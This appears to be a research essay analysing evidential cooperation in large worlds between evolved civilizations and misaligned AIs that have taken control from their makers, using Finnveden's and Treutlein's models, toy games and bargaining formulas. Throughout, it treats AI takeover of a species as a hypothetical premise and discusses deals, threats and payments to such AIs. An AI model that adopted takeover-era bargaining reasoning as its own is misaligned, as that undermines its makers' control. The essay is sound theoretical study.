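The multiplier of 2.5 assumes that we have no influence on misaligned AIs. Finnveden discusses what happens when they are included only in words, but his model also gives a formula. Suppose there are *R* AI-run civilizations for every evolved one, and our average influence on them is *k* times our average influence on evolved ones. Including them multiplies the sum Σ*c*(*i*) by 1 + *Rk*. If we share none of their values, *v*(*i*) is zero for each of them and Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) stays the same. So

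multiplier with AI-run civilizations = multiplier without them × (1 + *Rk*)

If neither *R* nor *k* is more than 1, this factor can't be more than 2. That explains Finnveden's claim that ECL with AI "won't more than double" the value of helping distant civilizations. The number matters only through the product *Rk*, so his conclusion can hold even if the two groups differ in size. If AI-run civilizations were nine times as numerous but we influenced each of them a tenth as much, the factor would be 1.9.

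The value of giving a unit to a random civilization also depends on who might receive it. Finnveden assumes that others would appreciate our help about as much as we would appreciate theirs. If only evolved civilizations could receive the gifts, misaligned AIs would gain nothing from the arrangement and have no reason to join it, so the random civilization must sometimes be an AI-run one. If we share no values with AIs, the average overlap among possible recipients falls from *f* to *f*/(1 + *R*). The last two columns of the table account for this, using Finnveden's numbers for evolved civilizations.

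| *R* | *k* | Factor 1 + *Rk* | Worth to us of a unit for a random civilization, cooperating with evolved ones only | The same, cooperating with AI-run ones too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 23% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The factor of 10.9 raises the value only from about 0.5% to about 5% of a unit for ourselves. A unit for a random *evolved* civilization is worth 45% of a unit for ourselves when we cooperate only with evolved ones. If we wrongly applied the factor to that 45%, we would be assuming that the AIs help us without getting anything in return, and we would conclude that we should give up almost five units of our own to help one random civilization by one unit.

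The dilution matters less if one action can help many civilizations at once. An AI that avoids starting conflicts, for example, might benefit everyone it deals with. Helping more AI-run civilizations would then not reduce the benefit to evolved ones, and the large factor would apply to a larger total. Finnveden deliberately leaves out how many civilizations an intervention would reach, so we can't use his model to judge which case is more realistic.

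The bottom row also depends on counting only the evolved civilizations that kept control of their AI. If we compare the AIs with all pre-AI civilizations, and still influence each AI a tenth as much as each of those civilizations, *R* is 0.99 and the factor is only 1.1. *R* and *k* therefore have to refer to the same comparison group. If the civilizations that kept control are so old and changed that their decisions hardly correlate with ours, *k* will be higher when measured against them.

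Uncertainty about the takeover share *p* makes the factor smaller still. Suppose again that *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so that we expect 500 civilizations of each kind out of 1,000, and that *k* is 0.3. Using the expected numbers, *R* is 1 and the factor would be 1.3. But a gift to a random civilization is worth nine times as much to us if *p* is 10%, because nine times as many civilizations then have evolved values, so that case gets more weight. In Finnveden's model, including AIs would increase the expected value of helping a random civilization by only about 7%. A small chance of a huge AI majority adds even less, because with such a majority a gift would almost always go to an AI whose values we don't share.

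### Unequal gifts and different choices

Few distant civilizations will face exactly our choice. Finnveden calls the assumption that they do "a bit shaky", but points out that it doesn't have to hold for all of them. If a civilization has no analogous choice, its *c*(*i*) is zero and it drops out of the multiplier. The argument then depends on whether the remaining civilizations would gain about as much from our help as we would from theirs.

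Their options can also look very different from ours. Chi and Aldred describe three agents who reason alike but can't help each other in pairs:

- Agent A can keep $1, or clap her hands to give B $4.
- Agent B can keep $1, or whir her antenna to give C $5.
- Agent C can keep $2, or stamp her wheel to give A $7.

A can think of her choice as keeping or giving, and expect C to think of hers the same way. If A is confident enough that their choices will match, she should give up her dollar, because C's gift is worth $7 to her. The example works because the agents know that they reason alike and know one another's payoffs. We don't know whether an alien civilization reasons as we do or what its payoffs are, and we know even less about a misaligned AI.

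The size of the gifts can also differ. If an AI-run civilization can give *s* times as much as an evolved one, the factor becomes 1 + *Rks*. When both kinds give the same share of their resources, *R* × *s* is the resource ratio. In the earlier case, the takeover share is only 10%, but AI-run civilizations hold about 11 times the resources because few of the others expand. With *k* at 0.1, the factor is about 1.01 when counting civilizations and 2.1 when counting resources. So if AI-run civilizations expand much more often, they could more than double the value of cooperating even as a small minority.

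A unit of benefit is hard to define across civilizations with different values. Without ECL, Finnveden can avoid the problem, since we value each benefit by our own standards. With ECL, the other civilizations' standards matter too, because they need a reason to make the analogous choice. Treutlein and Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, separately model the bargaining problem of how civilizations might agree on terms.

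The model also treats value overlap as a fixed fraction, even though some goods might satisfy many value systems at once. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Suppose each person values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own copies. Each person then gets a thousand times as much value if everyone makes the shared good as if everyone makes copies, although anyone acting alone would do better to make copies.

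Forethought tentatively takes the argument as a reason to encourage ECL. Finnveden describes how cooperating civilizations could look for the values they share and benefit those, instead of giving each other random benefits, most of which are worth little to us. A benefit to shared values might be worth almost as much to us as a benefit to ourselves. This would help most with evolved civilizations if they tend to share more of our values than misaligned AIs do.

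### If we share some values with misaligned AIs

The factor 1 + *Rk* assumes that misaligned AIs value nothing that humans value. But their makers were usually not human, so an AI's values could differ from its makers' and still overlap with ours. If an AI filled its makers' galaxy with pleasure against their wishes, a human who cares mainly about pleasure might consider that a very good outcome.

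Suppose that we value a benefit to a typical AI-run civilization at a fraction *w* of a benefit to our own. If our influence on AIs doesn't depend on how much of our values they share, the factor becomes

(1 + *Rk*) / (1 + *Rkw*/*g*)

Here *g* is the average overlap between our values and those of evolved civilizations, weighted by how much we influence each of them. On Finnveden's numbers, *g* is about 39%. The unweighted average is lower, at 18%, because he thinks we have more influence on civilizations whose values are like ours.

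| *R* and *k* | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1% | *w* = 5% | *w* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1, *k* = 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| *R* = 9, *k* = 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| *R* = 99, *k* = 0.1 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overlap lowers the factor because we lose something when we influence an AI to help others. The AI gives away resources it would have used for its own goals, which we now partly care about. The effect is small unless AIs add a lot to our total influence. At 10% overlap, the factor can't exceed about 3.9, no matter how many AI-run civilizations there are.

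The same overlap makes helping a random civilization much more valuable even before we account for ECL. With 99 AI-run civilizations for every evolved one, a unit for a random civilization is worth about 0.2% of a unit for ourselves if we share nothing with AIs, and about 10% if we share a tenth of their values. In the second case, the number of AI-run civilizations matters mainly because we care about some of what they want. A causal decision theorist who cared about distant places could accept that reason too.

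Finnveden assumes that average overlap is between 0 and 1, but some AIs might want things we think are terrible, such as worlds full of suffering, and their overlap with us would be negative. If AI-run civilizations were as numerous as evolved ones, AI values would have to be quite strongly opposed to ours, with an average overlap of about −18%, before helping a random civilization did more harm than good by our standards. If AI-run civilizations outnumbered evolved ones 99 to one, an average of −0.2% would be enough.

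## Is our choice evidence about what a misaligned AI will choose?

Including AI-run civilizations multiplies the value of cooperating by 1 + *Rk*, so even a large AI majority adds little if *k*, our relative influence on AIs, is close enough to zero. An influence of 0.1 percentage points on an AI would mean, for example, that we expect it to help distant civilizations with probability 30.1% if we help and 30% if we don't.

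Finnveden expects us to have less influence on AIs than on evolved aliens, but he doesn't commit to a low *k*. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the priority of our own. That priority depends on the ratio of our influence on AIs to our influence on civilizations that share our values. Given his guesses about evolved civilizations, a ratio of one half would put *k* at about 1.1. In a footnote to his post on distant civilizations, he adds that on reflection he might find cooperating with misaligned AIs just as reasonable as cooperating with evolved species that haven't built advanced AI.

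### An argument that leaves values out

The argument that our choice is evidence about a misaligned AI's choice extends Finnveden's point that the case for ECL looks much the same whichever universe-wide values you hold. An AI that has replaced its makers and wants as many crystals as possible can follow the same reasoning as a human who wants flourishing societies.

Agents can reach the same answer without having similar brains, as when a calculator and a child both work out that 17 × 23 is 391. The argument for ECL is far more disputed than multiplication, but our response to it could still be evidence about an AI's response, because both might depend on whether the argument is sound. Suppose we give it a 50% chance of being sound, highly capable AIs accept it if and only if it is sound, and we judge such arguments correctly 60% of the time. The probability that the AIs accept it is then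 60% if we accept it and 40% if we reject it, so our influence on them is 20 percentage points.

This sort of link is strongest with whoever is best at finding the right answer. If evolved civilizations are also right only 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of yours, your influence on them is 4 percentage points. Then *k* would be 5, and Finnveden's view that we have less reason to cooperate with AIs would be wrong.

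The weakness of this argument is that it connects our *judgment* to the AIs' judgment. By the time we act, we already know what we think of ECL, so going on to help may add very little evidence about whether ECL is sound. Similarly, in Oesterheld's reply about chewing gum, someone who already knows about their craving learns little from deciding to chew. Our choice itself is evidence only if it helps settle some remaining uncertainty, such as whether agents who find ECL persuasive actually act on it when that requires a sacrifice. That could depend on temperament and habits, where we have less reason to expect AIs to resemble us.

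We have some evidence that people with different values respond to ECL in similar ways. Finnveden points out that people who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering have thought about ECL similarly, which he says makes the case for cooperation between them more robust. We have no such evidence about AIs that control civilizations.

Tests on today's language models can give only indirect evidence about what a misaligned AI will choose. Researchers can give a model Newcomb's problem, or a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and see whether its answers follow EDT or CDT. But a model trained on human writing about these problems can repeat an argument without being disposed to act on it. A misaligned AI that has taken control may also have been trained very differently, or have changed its own reasoning since. Even if a future AI did follow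 EDT, that alone wouldn't show that its choices are correlated with ours.

### When reasoning and values have the same source

One objection that also matters here is that whatever makes agents' decisions correlate also shapes their values. If so, our decisions correlate mainly with those of agents who already want what we want, and cooperating with them means doing what we would have done anyway. DiGiovanni, whose model of decision-making suggests the same thing, doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too.

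This objection also reduces what AIs would add to ECL with evolved civilizations. Our average influence on evolved civilizations is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*, where *f* is the average value overlap, and *a* and *b* are our influence weighted by how much of our values they do and don't share. Suppose AIs share none of our values, but otherwise correlate with us as well as evolved civilizations that share none of them. Then

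*k* = *b* / [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*]

The table uses Finnveden's estimate of 18% for *f* and assumes equal numbers of AI-run and evolved civilizations.

| *b*/*a* | *k* | Factor 1 + *Rk* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

If correlation depends on values as strongly as in the bottom row, AIs add only 5%, even before we consider that their minds might be stranger than those of evolved aliens.

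But misaligned AIs could be an exception to the idea that reasoning and values come from the same source. An AI trained on its makers' writing could inherit their concepts and ways of arguing, even though its values, by definition, differ greatly from what they intended. So an AI built by a species much like us might think about ECL roughly as we do and still want something very different.

That would be enough for a substantial *k*, even if we had influence on only a tiny fraction of AIs. Suppose one species in a million resembles humanity, and our influence is 10% on each of those species and zero on the rest. Suppose also that takeovers are as common among these species as elsewhere, and that the AIs that take over from them keep enough of their makers' reasoning for our influence on them to be 4%. Then *k* is 4% / 10% = 0.4, because the other species and their AIs add nothing to either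 average. How much of that reasoning would survive after an AI had redesigned itself many times is a separate question.

Another objection is that correlation might be too fragile even between similar agents. To reach matching decisions through ECL, two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of updating on evidence, and similar enough evidence about each other. The same person might accept ECL after reading a clear explanation and reject it after reading a confused one. If such small differences decide the outcome, our choice is weak evidence about what we will choose next week and even weaker evidence about what an AI will choose.

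Weak evidence can still be enough, since only relative influence matters when there are many agents. The harder part of the objection is that if correlation is this fragile, we can't tell which values the correlated agents have. We could then give something up trying to help them without producing the kind of benefit that would make them likely to help us.

Finnveden suggests that we have to rely on basic guesses about alien values. Aliens probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbors to ones prone to conflict. Most AIs with goals that take resources would probably share these preferences. So fragility is a stronger objection to trying to satisfy particular alien tastes than to making our own AI less likely to start conflicts. But this doesn't show that the link between our choice and a misaligned AI's is strong enough to justify even that.

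### What an AI would already know

Even an AI that reasoned just as we do would know things we don't. Under EDT, your choice can be evidence only about what you haven't yet learned, so learning more can reduce your influence. Finnveden says that information can in some way harm every decision theory formalized so far.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how quickly an agent's choice could become weaker evidence about what others will do as it observes more of their choices. Suppose the agent initially considers every rate of cooperation equally likely and treats its own choice as another draw from the same population as other civilizations' choices. If it has already seen *n* civilizations decide, cooperating rather than defecting raises its probability that the next one will cooperate by 1/(*n* + 3).

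| Decisions already seen | Influence on the next civilization |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 percentage points |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

An AI could learn about decisions like ours from its makers' history, from aliens it met while expanding, or from detailed simulations of young species. If this reduced its influence on every kind of civilization equally, it might still have reason to cooperate under ECL. But it could easily know more about one kind of civilization than another. If it had seen the decisions of 1,000 evolved species but only ten AI-run civilizations, and treated these as separate populations, its influence on the next evolved species would be about 1/77 of its influence on the next AI-run civilization. It would then have much more reason to cooperate with other AIs than with us.

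Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example of how such differences arise. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person paid, except that the first to decide, chosen at random, is told "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Each person therefore has little influence on the neighbor to their right, whose choice they have probably already learned, but may have a lot of influence on the neighbor to their left. Paying can still be worthwhile, because the neighbor on the left is the one who can send them money.

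He then looks at which agents are worth helping when influence runs in only one direction. Alice, Bob and Carol can now each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has 50% influence on Bob, Bob has 50% on Carol, and Carol has 50% on Alice, with no influence in the opposite direction.

- If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she can influence, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, whom he can influence. Alice gains nothing and loses $1.
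- If Alice sends money to Carol, who can influence her, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice. She expects 50% × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

So under EDT, an agent should help those who think they can influence it. Finnveden thinks this gives the agent a reason to help only if there is a closed circle in which each agent thinks it can influence the next.

This creates a serious problem for cooperation with a well-informed AI. Suppose our choice is evidence about what it will do, but it already knows how species like ours behave, so its own choice gives it no evidence about what we will do. On Finnveden's principle, we would then probably have no acausal reason to help it, because it can't influence us. It would have no reason to help us either, unless some other chain of influence led from it back to us. An AI that foresaw this would not treat its decision as analogous to ours, and we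 should then expect our influence on it to disappear.

A younger AI could complete a circle of cooperation. Suppose we influence the old AI, the old AI influences a young AI that it knows little about, and the young AI influences us because it hasn't yet learned how species like ours behave. Each could then help the one that influences it, so the old AI would help us, the young AI would help the old one, and we would help the young one. Cooperation between evolved species and AIs therefore requires some AIs, but not all, to be ignorant about us.

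It could be worth finding out which AIs these are. In another version of the example, Finnveden lets people pay $0.10 to check whether a particular link exists. Each link is equally likely to give complete influence or none. Alice's choice of rule is evidence about Bob's only if she influences him.

| Alice's rule | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Send money to Carol without checking anything | $0.50 |
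| Check whether Alice influences Bob, and send only if she does | $0.15 |
| Check whether Carol influences Alice, and send only if she does | $0.90 |

If Alice sends money only when she influences Bob, she pays half as much, but Bob then follows the analogous rule and sends her money only if he influences Carol, which halves what Alice receives. If Alice instead sends money only when Carol influences her, Bob's analogous rule is to send Alice money whenever she influences him. She still pays only half the time, but loses none of the money her choice could bring her. For us, the comparable question is whether distant AIs could regard *their* choices as evidence about *ours*, and we can't answer it from *k* alone.

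An AI might avoid the effects of learning too much by settling its policy early. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent designing a successor would want it to help the agents that the parent correlated with when designing it. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma in which paying $1 gives the other side $10. One program always refuses to pay. The other acts on its owner's original beliefs and would pay, because it expects the other side's matching program to do the same. But Alice thinks her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any program will do. She therefore expects to lose $1 and gain nothing by sending the cooperative program, so she chooses the one that refuses.

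Whether our choice is evidence about a misaligned AI's policy could depend on when the AI or one of its predecessors first decided how to treat distant civilizations. If it decided soon after taking control, before studying how other species behave, our choice might still be evidence. If it waited until it had simulated thousands of species, it would be too late to commit to cooperating with them. An AI that committed early could still keep learning. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would want its successor to investigate who could have influenced its parent.

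These results assume that agents don't predict each other's choices, although the circle example relaxes this. If an AI predicted our choice and rewarded us for helping, we would have a new reason to help. Finnveden sets that kind of cooperation aside. It depends on the AI's willingness to reward us, which similar reasoning wouldn't guarantee.

### Which AIs drop out

We can leave out AIs with purely local values, just as we leave out evolved civilizations with such values. An example is an AI that cares only about a reward signal in its own hardware. But many simple goals aren't limited to one place. An AI that wants as many crystals as possible might value crystals it will never see just as much as those nearby.

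Our choice is also not evidence about what AIs that reject acausal reasoning will choose. How common such AIs are could depend on how developers train them. If an AI trains mostly with opponents whose behavior doesn't depend on its reasoning, it has no reason to learn to treat its own choices as evidence about theirs. If developers train many copies together and reward them jointly, AIs that expect their copies to choose as they do may get more reward. Even then, an AI might cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

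An AI could also help distant civilizations for reasons unrelated to ECL, perhaps because training left it with a general habit of being helpful. Our unreflective kindness might correlate with that habit. But if we help *because* of ECL, our decision is little evidence about what the AI will do, because it depends on reasoning the AI never goes through. Chi and Aldred therefore say that the relevant agents are, to a first approximation, those that engage in ECL.

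Evolved species can drop out for the same reasons, so *k* depends on whether AIs drop out more often. Most humans don't act on ECL, and many would reject it. The table starts with 1,000 civilizations of each kind, and its numbers are invented. Each row counts only the civilizations that also meet the conditions in the rows above.

| Civilizations that | AI-run | Pre-AI evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
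| Have universe-wide values | 500 | 200 |
| Accept acausal reasoning | 250 | 50 |
| Don't yet know too much about how others choose | 25 | 50 |

If we have the same influence on each remaining civilization, *k* is 0.5. Without the condition about knowledge, *k* would be 5, because AIs in this example are more likely than evolved species to have universe-wide values and accept acausal reasoning. Someone who thinks *k* is low therefore needs a reason why AIs would drop out more often than evolved species, or why we have less influence on those that remain, and not just the fact that many AIs wouldn't engage in ECL. What AIs know may be the strongest such reason.

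### Correlations that nobody can check

It is unclear what fact about the world would make an estimate of the probability of influence correct. Suppose a human and an AI each follow a definite procedure that is too complicated for either of them to predict. There is a fact about what each will do, and the human will in fact help. But there may be no fact about what the AI would have done if the human's procedure had produced the opposite result, because that procedure *couldn't* have produced the opposite result from the same inputs.

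Even good predictors have little opportunity to correct mistaken beliefs about how much their decisions correlate with those of others. Suppose the human thinks that her helping raises the probability that the AI helps from 30% to 35%. If she helps, she can't test the 30% prediction, which was about the case where she doesn't. In ECL, she can't test the 35% prediction either, because she will never find out what a distant AI did. Two agents could therefore be equally good at predicting everything they can observe and still disagree permanently about how much their decisions correlate. The human might help because she believes in the correlation, while the AI refuses because it doesn't.

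This is a particular worry for cooperation with AIs. Humans can expect some agreement on such questions because their brains are similar and they learned to coordinate through a shared language. A misaligned AI may have learned to predict the world in a very different way, and its training may not have rewarded it for agreeing with distant species about situations that never arise.

The best reply is that there may be so few good methods for predicting complicated reasoning that most capable agents will find the same ones. Almost any competent reasoner will conclude that two copies of the same program give the same output when given the same input. If the methods that lead to this conclusion also settle less obvious cases, humans and AIs might largely agree about their correlations without communicating. But near-copies are the easy case, and agreement about them is weak evidence about whether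 an AI would see any connection between its own decision and a human's.

ECL can still make sense if we and an AI disagree about whether our decisions are correlated, since under EDT we act on our own expectations. But those expectations have to account for the AI's view. Suppose we think our influence on a typical AI would be 5 percentage points if it also saw a link between our decisions and zero if it didn't. If we think there's a 30% chance that it sees the link, our expected influence is 1.5 points. The same correction applies to evolved aliens, who might also see no link, so it lowers *k* only if AIs are less likely than evolved aliens to see one.

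## Could evolved species and AIs strike a deal, and do numbers set its terms?

The model behind the factor 1 + *Rk* gives every civilization the same two options. An evolved species and a misaligned AI will rarely face matching options, so each needs some idea of which of the other's actions corresponds to its own. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests treating the choice of a *procedure* as the action. Each agent looks for a joint plan that specifies what every participant should do, then carries out its own part. The plan has to leave each participant better off, judged by that participant's values, than if it had simply pursued those values. It should also be fair and natural enough that the others are likely to find the same plan.

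The argument for following this procedure doesn't depend on an agent's particular circumstances. So one agent's decision to follow it could be evidence that others are following it too, even if their parts in the plan are very different.

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any amount, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. In expectation, Alice gains only if Bob's payment is above $2, and Bob gains only if it is below $2.50. Finnveden thinks they might settle on $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about $0.17. They never talk, so each has to work out that figure alone.

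### Paperclips and staples

Now suppose Alice cares only about paperclips and Bob only about staples. Where Alice lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so she can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up. Where Bob lives, both cost $6, so he can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each thinks that following the procedure themselves makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to follow it.

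Write *c*(A,B) for the influence Alice thinks she has on Bob, and *c*(B,A) for the influence he thinks he has on her. Her part of the plan costs her *l*(A) and gives him *g*(B), while his costs him *l*(B) and gives her *g*(A). Bob can also make his part larger or smaller by a factor *t*, which changes his cost and her benefit in proportion. The plan is worthwhile for both if

- for Alice, *c*(A,B) × *t* × *g*(A) > *l*(A);
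- for Bob, *c*(B,A) × *g*(B) > *t* × *l*(B).

In the example, Alice wants *t* to be above 10 and Bob wants it below 0.6, so they have no deal. In general, multiplying the two conditions makes *t* cancel. Some value of *t* works exactly when

*c*(A,B) × *c*(B,A) × [*g*(A) × *g*(B)] / [*l*(A) × *l*(B)] > 1

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.06.

The result changes if the universe contains huge numbers of paperclip-lovers in Alice's position and staple-lovers in Bob's. Alice's own factory then hardly matters to her compared with how her choice changes what she expects everyone else to do, including other paperclip-lovers. Suppose that following the procedure raises her estimate of the chance that each other paperclip-lover follows it by only 20 percentage points, and that the same holds among the staple-lovers. Alice now expects her side to lose much less from the plan, because most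 paperclip-lovers will act the same way whatever she chooses.

With *n*(A) paperclip-lovers and *n*(B) staple-lovers, the conditions become

- *n*(B) × *c*(A,B) × *t* × *g*(A) > *n*(A) × *c*(A,A) × *l*(A);
- *n*(A) × *c*(B,A) × *g*(B) > *n*(B) × *c*(B,B) × *t* × *l*(B).

Multiplying them again removes *t*, and this time it removes both group sizes as well:

[*c*(A,B) × *c*(B,A)] / [*c*(A,A) × *c*(B,B)] × [*g*(A) × *g*(B)] / [*l*(A) × *l*(B)] > 1

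The influence part is now (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.25, and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal exists.

Group sizes cancel out because the deal's terms can be unequal. The table shows how many paperclips each staple-lover would have to make for every paperclip each paperclip-lover gives up.

| Staple-lovers per paperclip-lover | Paperclips from each staple-lover |
|---|---|
| 1 | between 2 and 3 |
| 9 | between 0.22 and 0.33 |
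| 1/9 | between 18 and 27 |

If the staple-lovers are misaligned AIs, the paperclip-lovers are evolved civilizations, and the AIs outnumber the evolved civilizations nine to one, each AI gives a ninth as much as it would if the groups were the same size. As a group, the AIs still make two to three paperclips for every one the evolved civilizations give up.

This result is consistent with the factor 1 + *Rk*, which comes from a model in which every gift is the same size, so a larger AI group brings more gifts. If the size of the gifts can adjust, an enormous AI majority doesn't bring us enormous gains, because AIs won't give us more than our help is worth to them. The numbers determine how much each civilization gives up, but not whether a deal is possible.

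Whether a deal is possible depends on influence and on what each side would give up. Finnveden expects the influence part of the formula to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, since agents generally have more influence on those who resemble them. He considers a possible exception, in which EDT is common among AIs and rare among species that haven't built them. Suppose a human evidentialist has 10% influence on the average AI but only 1% on the average civilization like her own. Her influence on the other group divided by her influence on her own is then 10. An AI in the same universe would have 1% influence on civilizations like hers and 10% on other AIs, so its ratio is one tenth and the product of the two ratios is 1. An unusually high influence on AIs therefore doesn't make a deal easier if they have correspondingly little influence on us.

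For most pairs of groups, the condition is hard to meet. If we influence some kind of AI a tenth as much as we influence civilizations with our own values, and the same is true in reverse, the influence part of the condition is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each side would then have to do the other more than ten units of good for every unit it gave up. Ordinary production seldom makes such trades possible. They are more likely when one side badly wants something that the other can provide while giving up very little.

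The formula avoids one difficulty with comparing values. It divides each gain by a loss measured by the same standard, so it doesn't matter whether we count in paperclips, pleasure or dollars. But Finnveden's derivation also assumes that everyone within a group is in the same situation and that all of this is common knowledge. He is optimistic that cooperation could work despite considerable variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find.

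### What the larger group gets

Both sides can know that some deal exists without knowing which one to carry out. Treutlein proves that if agents' beliefs link their choices in the right way, any outcome at least as good for every type of agent as acting alone can be an equilibrium. So agents who never communicate need a further reason to expect the others to aim at the same outcome.

Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived from a few general principles. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get with no deal. In Treutlein's version, each type's gain is raised to the power of its share of the population, so more common types count for more. With these exponents, relabeling one type as two types with identical options and values doesn't change the solution.

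In one of his examples, all agents have the same resources, but each additional unit of any one kind of value takes more resources to produce than the last. Everyone therefore gains if all agents produce some of both kinds. When the two types of agent are equally common, each type gets 0.5 by acting alone and 0.71 under the deal. When one type is three times as common as the other, the results are as follows:

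| | Acting alone | Under the deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type (75%) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 23% |
| Rare type (25%) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 56% |

Under this deal, every agent spends about 85% of its resources on what the more common type values. If AI-run civilizations were more common, evolved ones would spend most of their resources on the AIs' goals and still get 56% more of what they wanted than without the deal. The example assumes that everyone follows the deal, but it shows how much the relative numbers of the two types can affect the terms, even when both sides gain at every ratio.

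Treutlein compares this with Oesterheld's proposal that everyone put all the value systems on a common scale and then maximize their sum. Treutlein shows that agents must all maximize the same weighted sum to leave no possible gains unused. But if they choose the weights by a general scaling rule, without looking at the outcome, some can end up worse off than with no deal. An AI that foresaw that it would be worse off would have no reason to take part.

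### When each side thinks it is common

Group sizes cancel only if the two sides agree about them, because then A's estimate of *n*(B)/*n*(A) times B's estimate of *n*(A)/*n*(B) is 1. Otherwise, we have to multiply the left side of Finnveden's condition by that product. Finnveden notes that the two sides might disagree, because each agent can treat its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. Such disagreement usually makes a deal harder to reach.

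The earlier example of Laplace's rule, in which every takeover share *p* starts out equally likely, shows roughly how large the effect could be. A civilization that kept control of its AI expects a third of species to lose control, so it expects half as many AI-run civilizations as ones like itself. An AI that took control expects two thirds of species to lose control, so it expects half as many surviving civilizations with evolved values as AI-run ones. Multiplying the two estimates gives ½ × ½ = 0.25, which would reduce the 1.5 in the paperclip example to 0.375 and rule out the deal.

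Pre-AI civilizations are in a better position because they don't yet know whether AI will take them over. Out of 1,000 species, we expect 500 takeovers, or half an AI-run civilization for each pre-AI one. The AI expects 667 takeovers among the same species, or 1.5 pre-AI civilizations for each AI-run one. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.75, and the deal still works, at about 1.13.

Treutlein examines how quickly the gains shrink when each type thinks the other is rarer. This depends on how fast the benefits of extra resources diminish. The table applies his two formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

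| Probability each type gives to another agent's being of the other type | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 33% | 12% | 45% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, lowering the probability from 50% to 25% reduces the gain by almost a factor of eight. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this pattern a "double decrease". Roughly, a type that you think is rare has less to offer you, and it also offers less because it thinks the same about you. In the logarithmic case, which follows an idea of the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, a small share of a vast universe is worth nearly as much as a large one. Agents then care far more about getting *some* deal than about its exact terms, and the gains shrink much less as the probability falls.

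So a deal between evolved species and AIs is most robust if at least one side is easily satisfied. Many human values may be easy to satisfy, since most people would be content with far less than a galaxy, but an AI that wants as many crystals as possible would be hard to satisfy. Treutlein's examples treat both types as alike in this respect, so they don't show how a deal would turn out between parties that differ in this way.

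### Leaving someone out, or threatening them

A deal that benefits everyone can still fail if some participants could do better without the rest. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three agents gets 3 by acting alone. The first two can help each other while giving up little, and would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other. The third can do almost nothing for them. The Nash bargaining solution for all three would give the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two have reason to leave the third out.

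A pre-AI civilization might be in the third agent's position if mature civilizations decided that it had little to offer. Its successors could have plenty to offer once it had developed AI, but by then its values might not have survived.

Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Finnveden describes a game in which two players can each press a button that costs them $1, gives the other $3 and takes $1 from a third person. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third person loses $2. The third person would prefer that nobody cooperated, and no available transfer can bring them back to zero while leaving the other two with at least $2 each. Similarly, two kinds of AI could both benefit from a deal in which each uses up resources in its own region that evolved species would have valued. Finnveden concedes that his procedure gives the wrong answer in this game, because it selects a three-way deal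 in which everyone gains, even though two of the players would do better by cooperating without the third.

Some proposals rely on threats instead of benefits. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* suggests that civilizations commit in advance to fight any misaligned AI they meet, or to create things that it hates. ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence.) An AI that expected to meet such civilizations might adopt some of its makers' values to avoid conflict. How much it would concede depends on how much of the universe it expects aligned civilizations to control. The proposal assumes that the resources of an expanding civilization grow with the cube of its age and that the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources. An AI twice as old as its opponent would then have an 11% chance of losing, so it might give up to 11% of what it has.

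Here a large AI majority hurts us directly, because it makes the threat less likely to come true. But the better reasons to reject the idea are that it requires civilizations to prepare for enormous destruction, and that an AI might refuse on principle to give in. Treutlein shows that if agents bargain from their worst threats, one of them can end up worse off than with no deal. He thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining.

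### Paying an AI to spare its makers

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes a deal in which civilizations that kept control of their AI would compensate AIs that took control elsewhere for leaving their makers alive on their home planets. Evolved species want this badly, and an AI would give up almost nothing to provide it.

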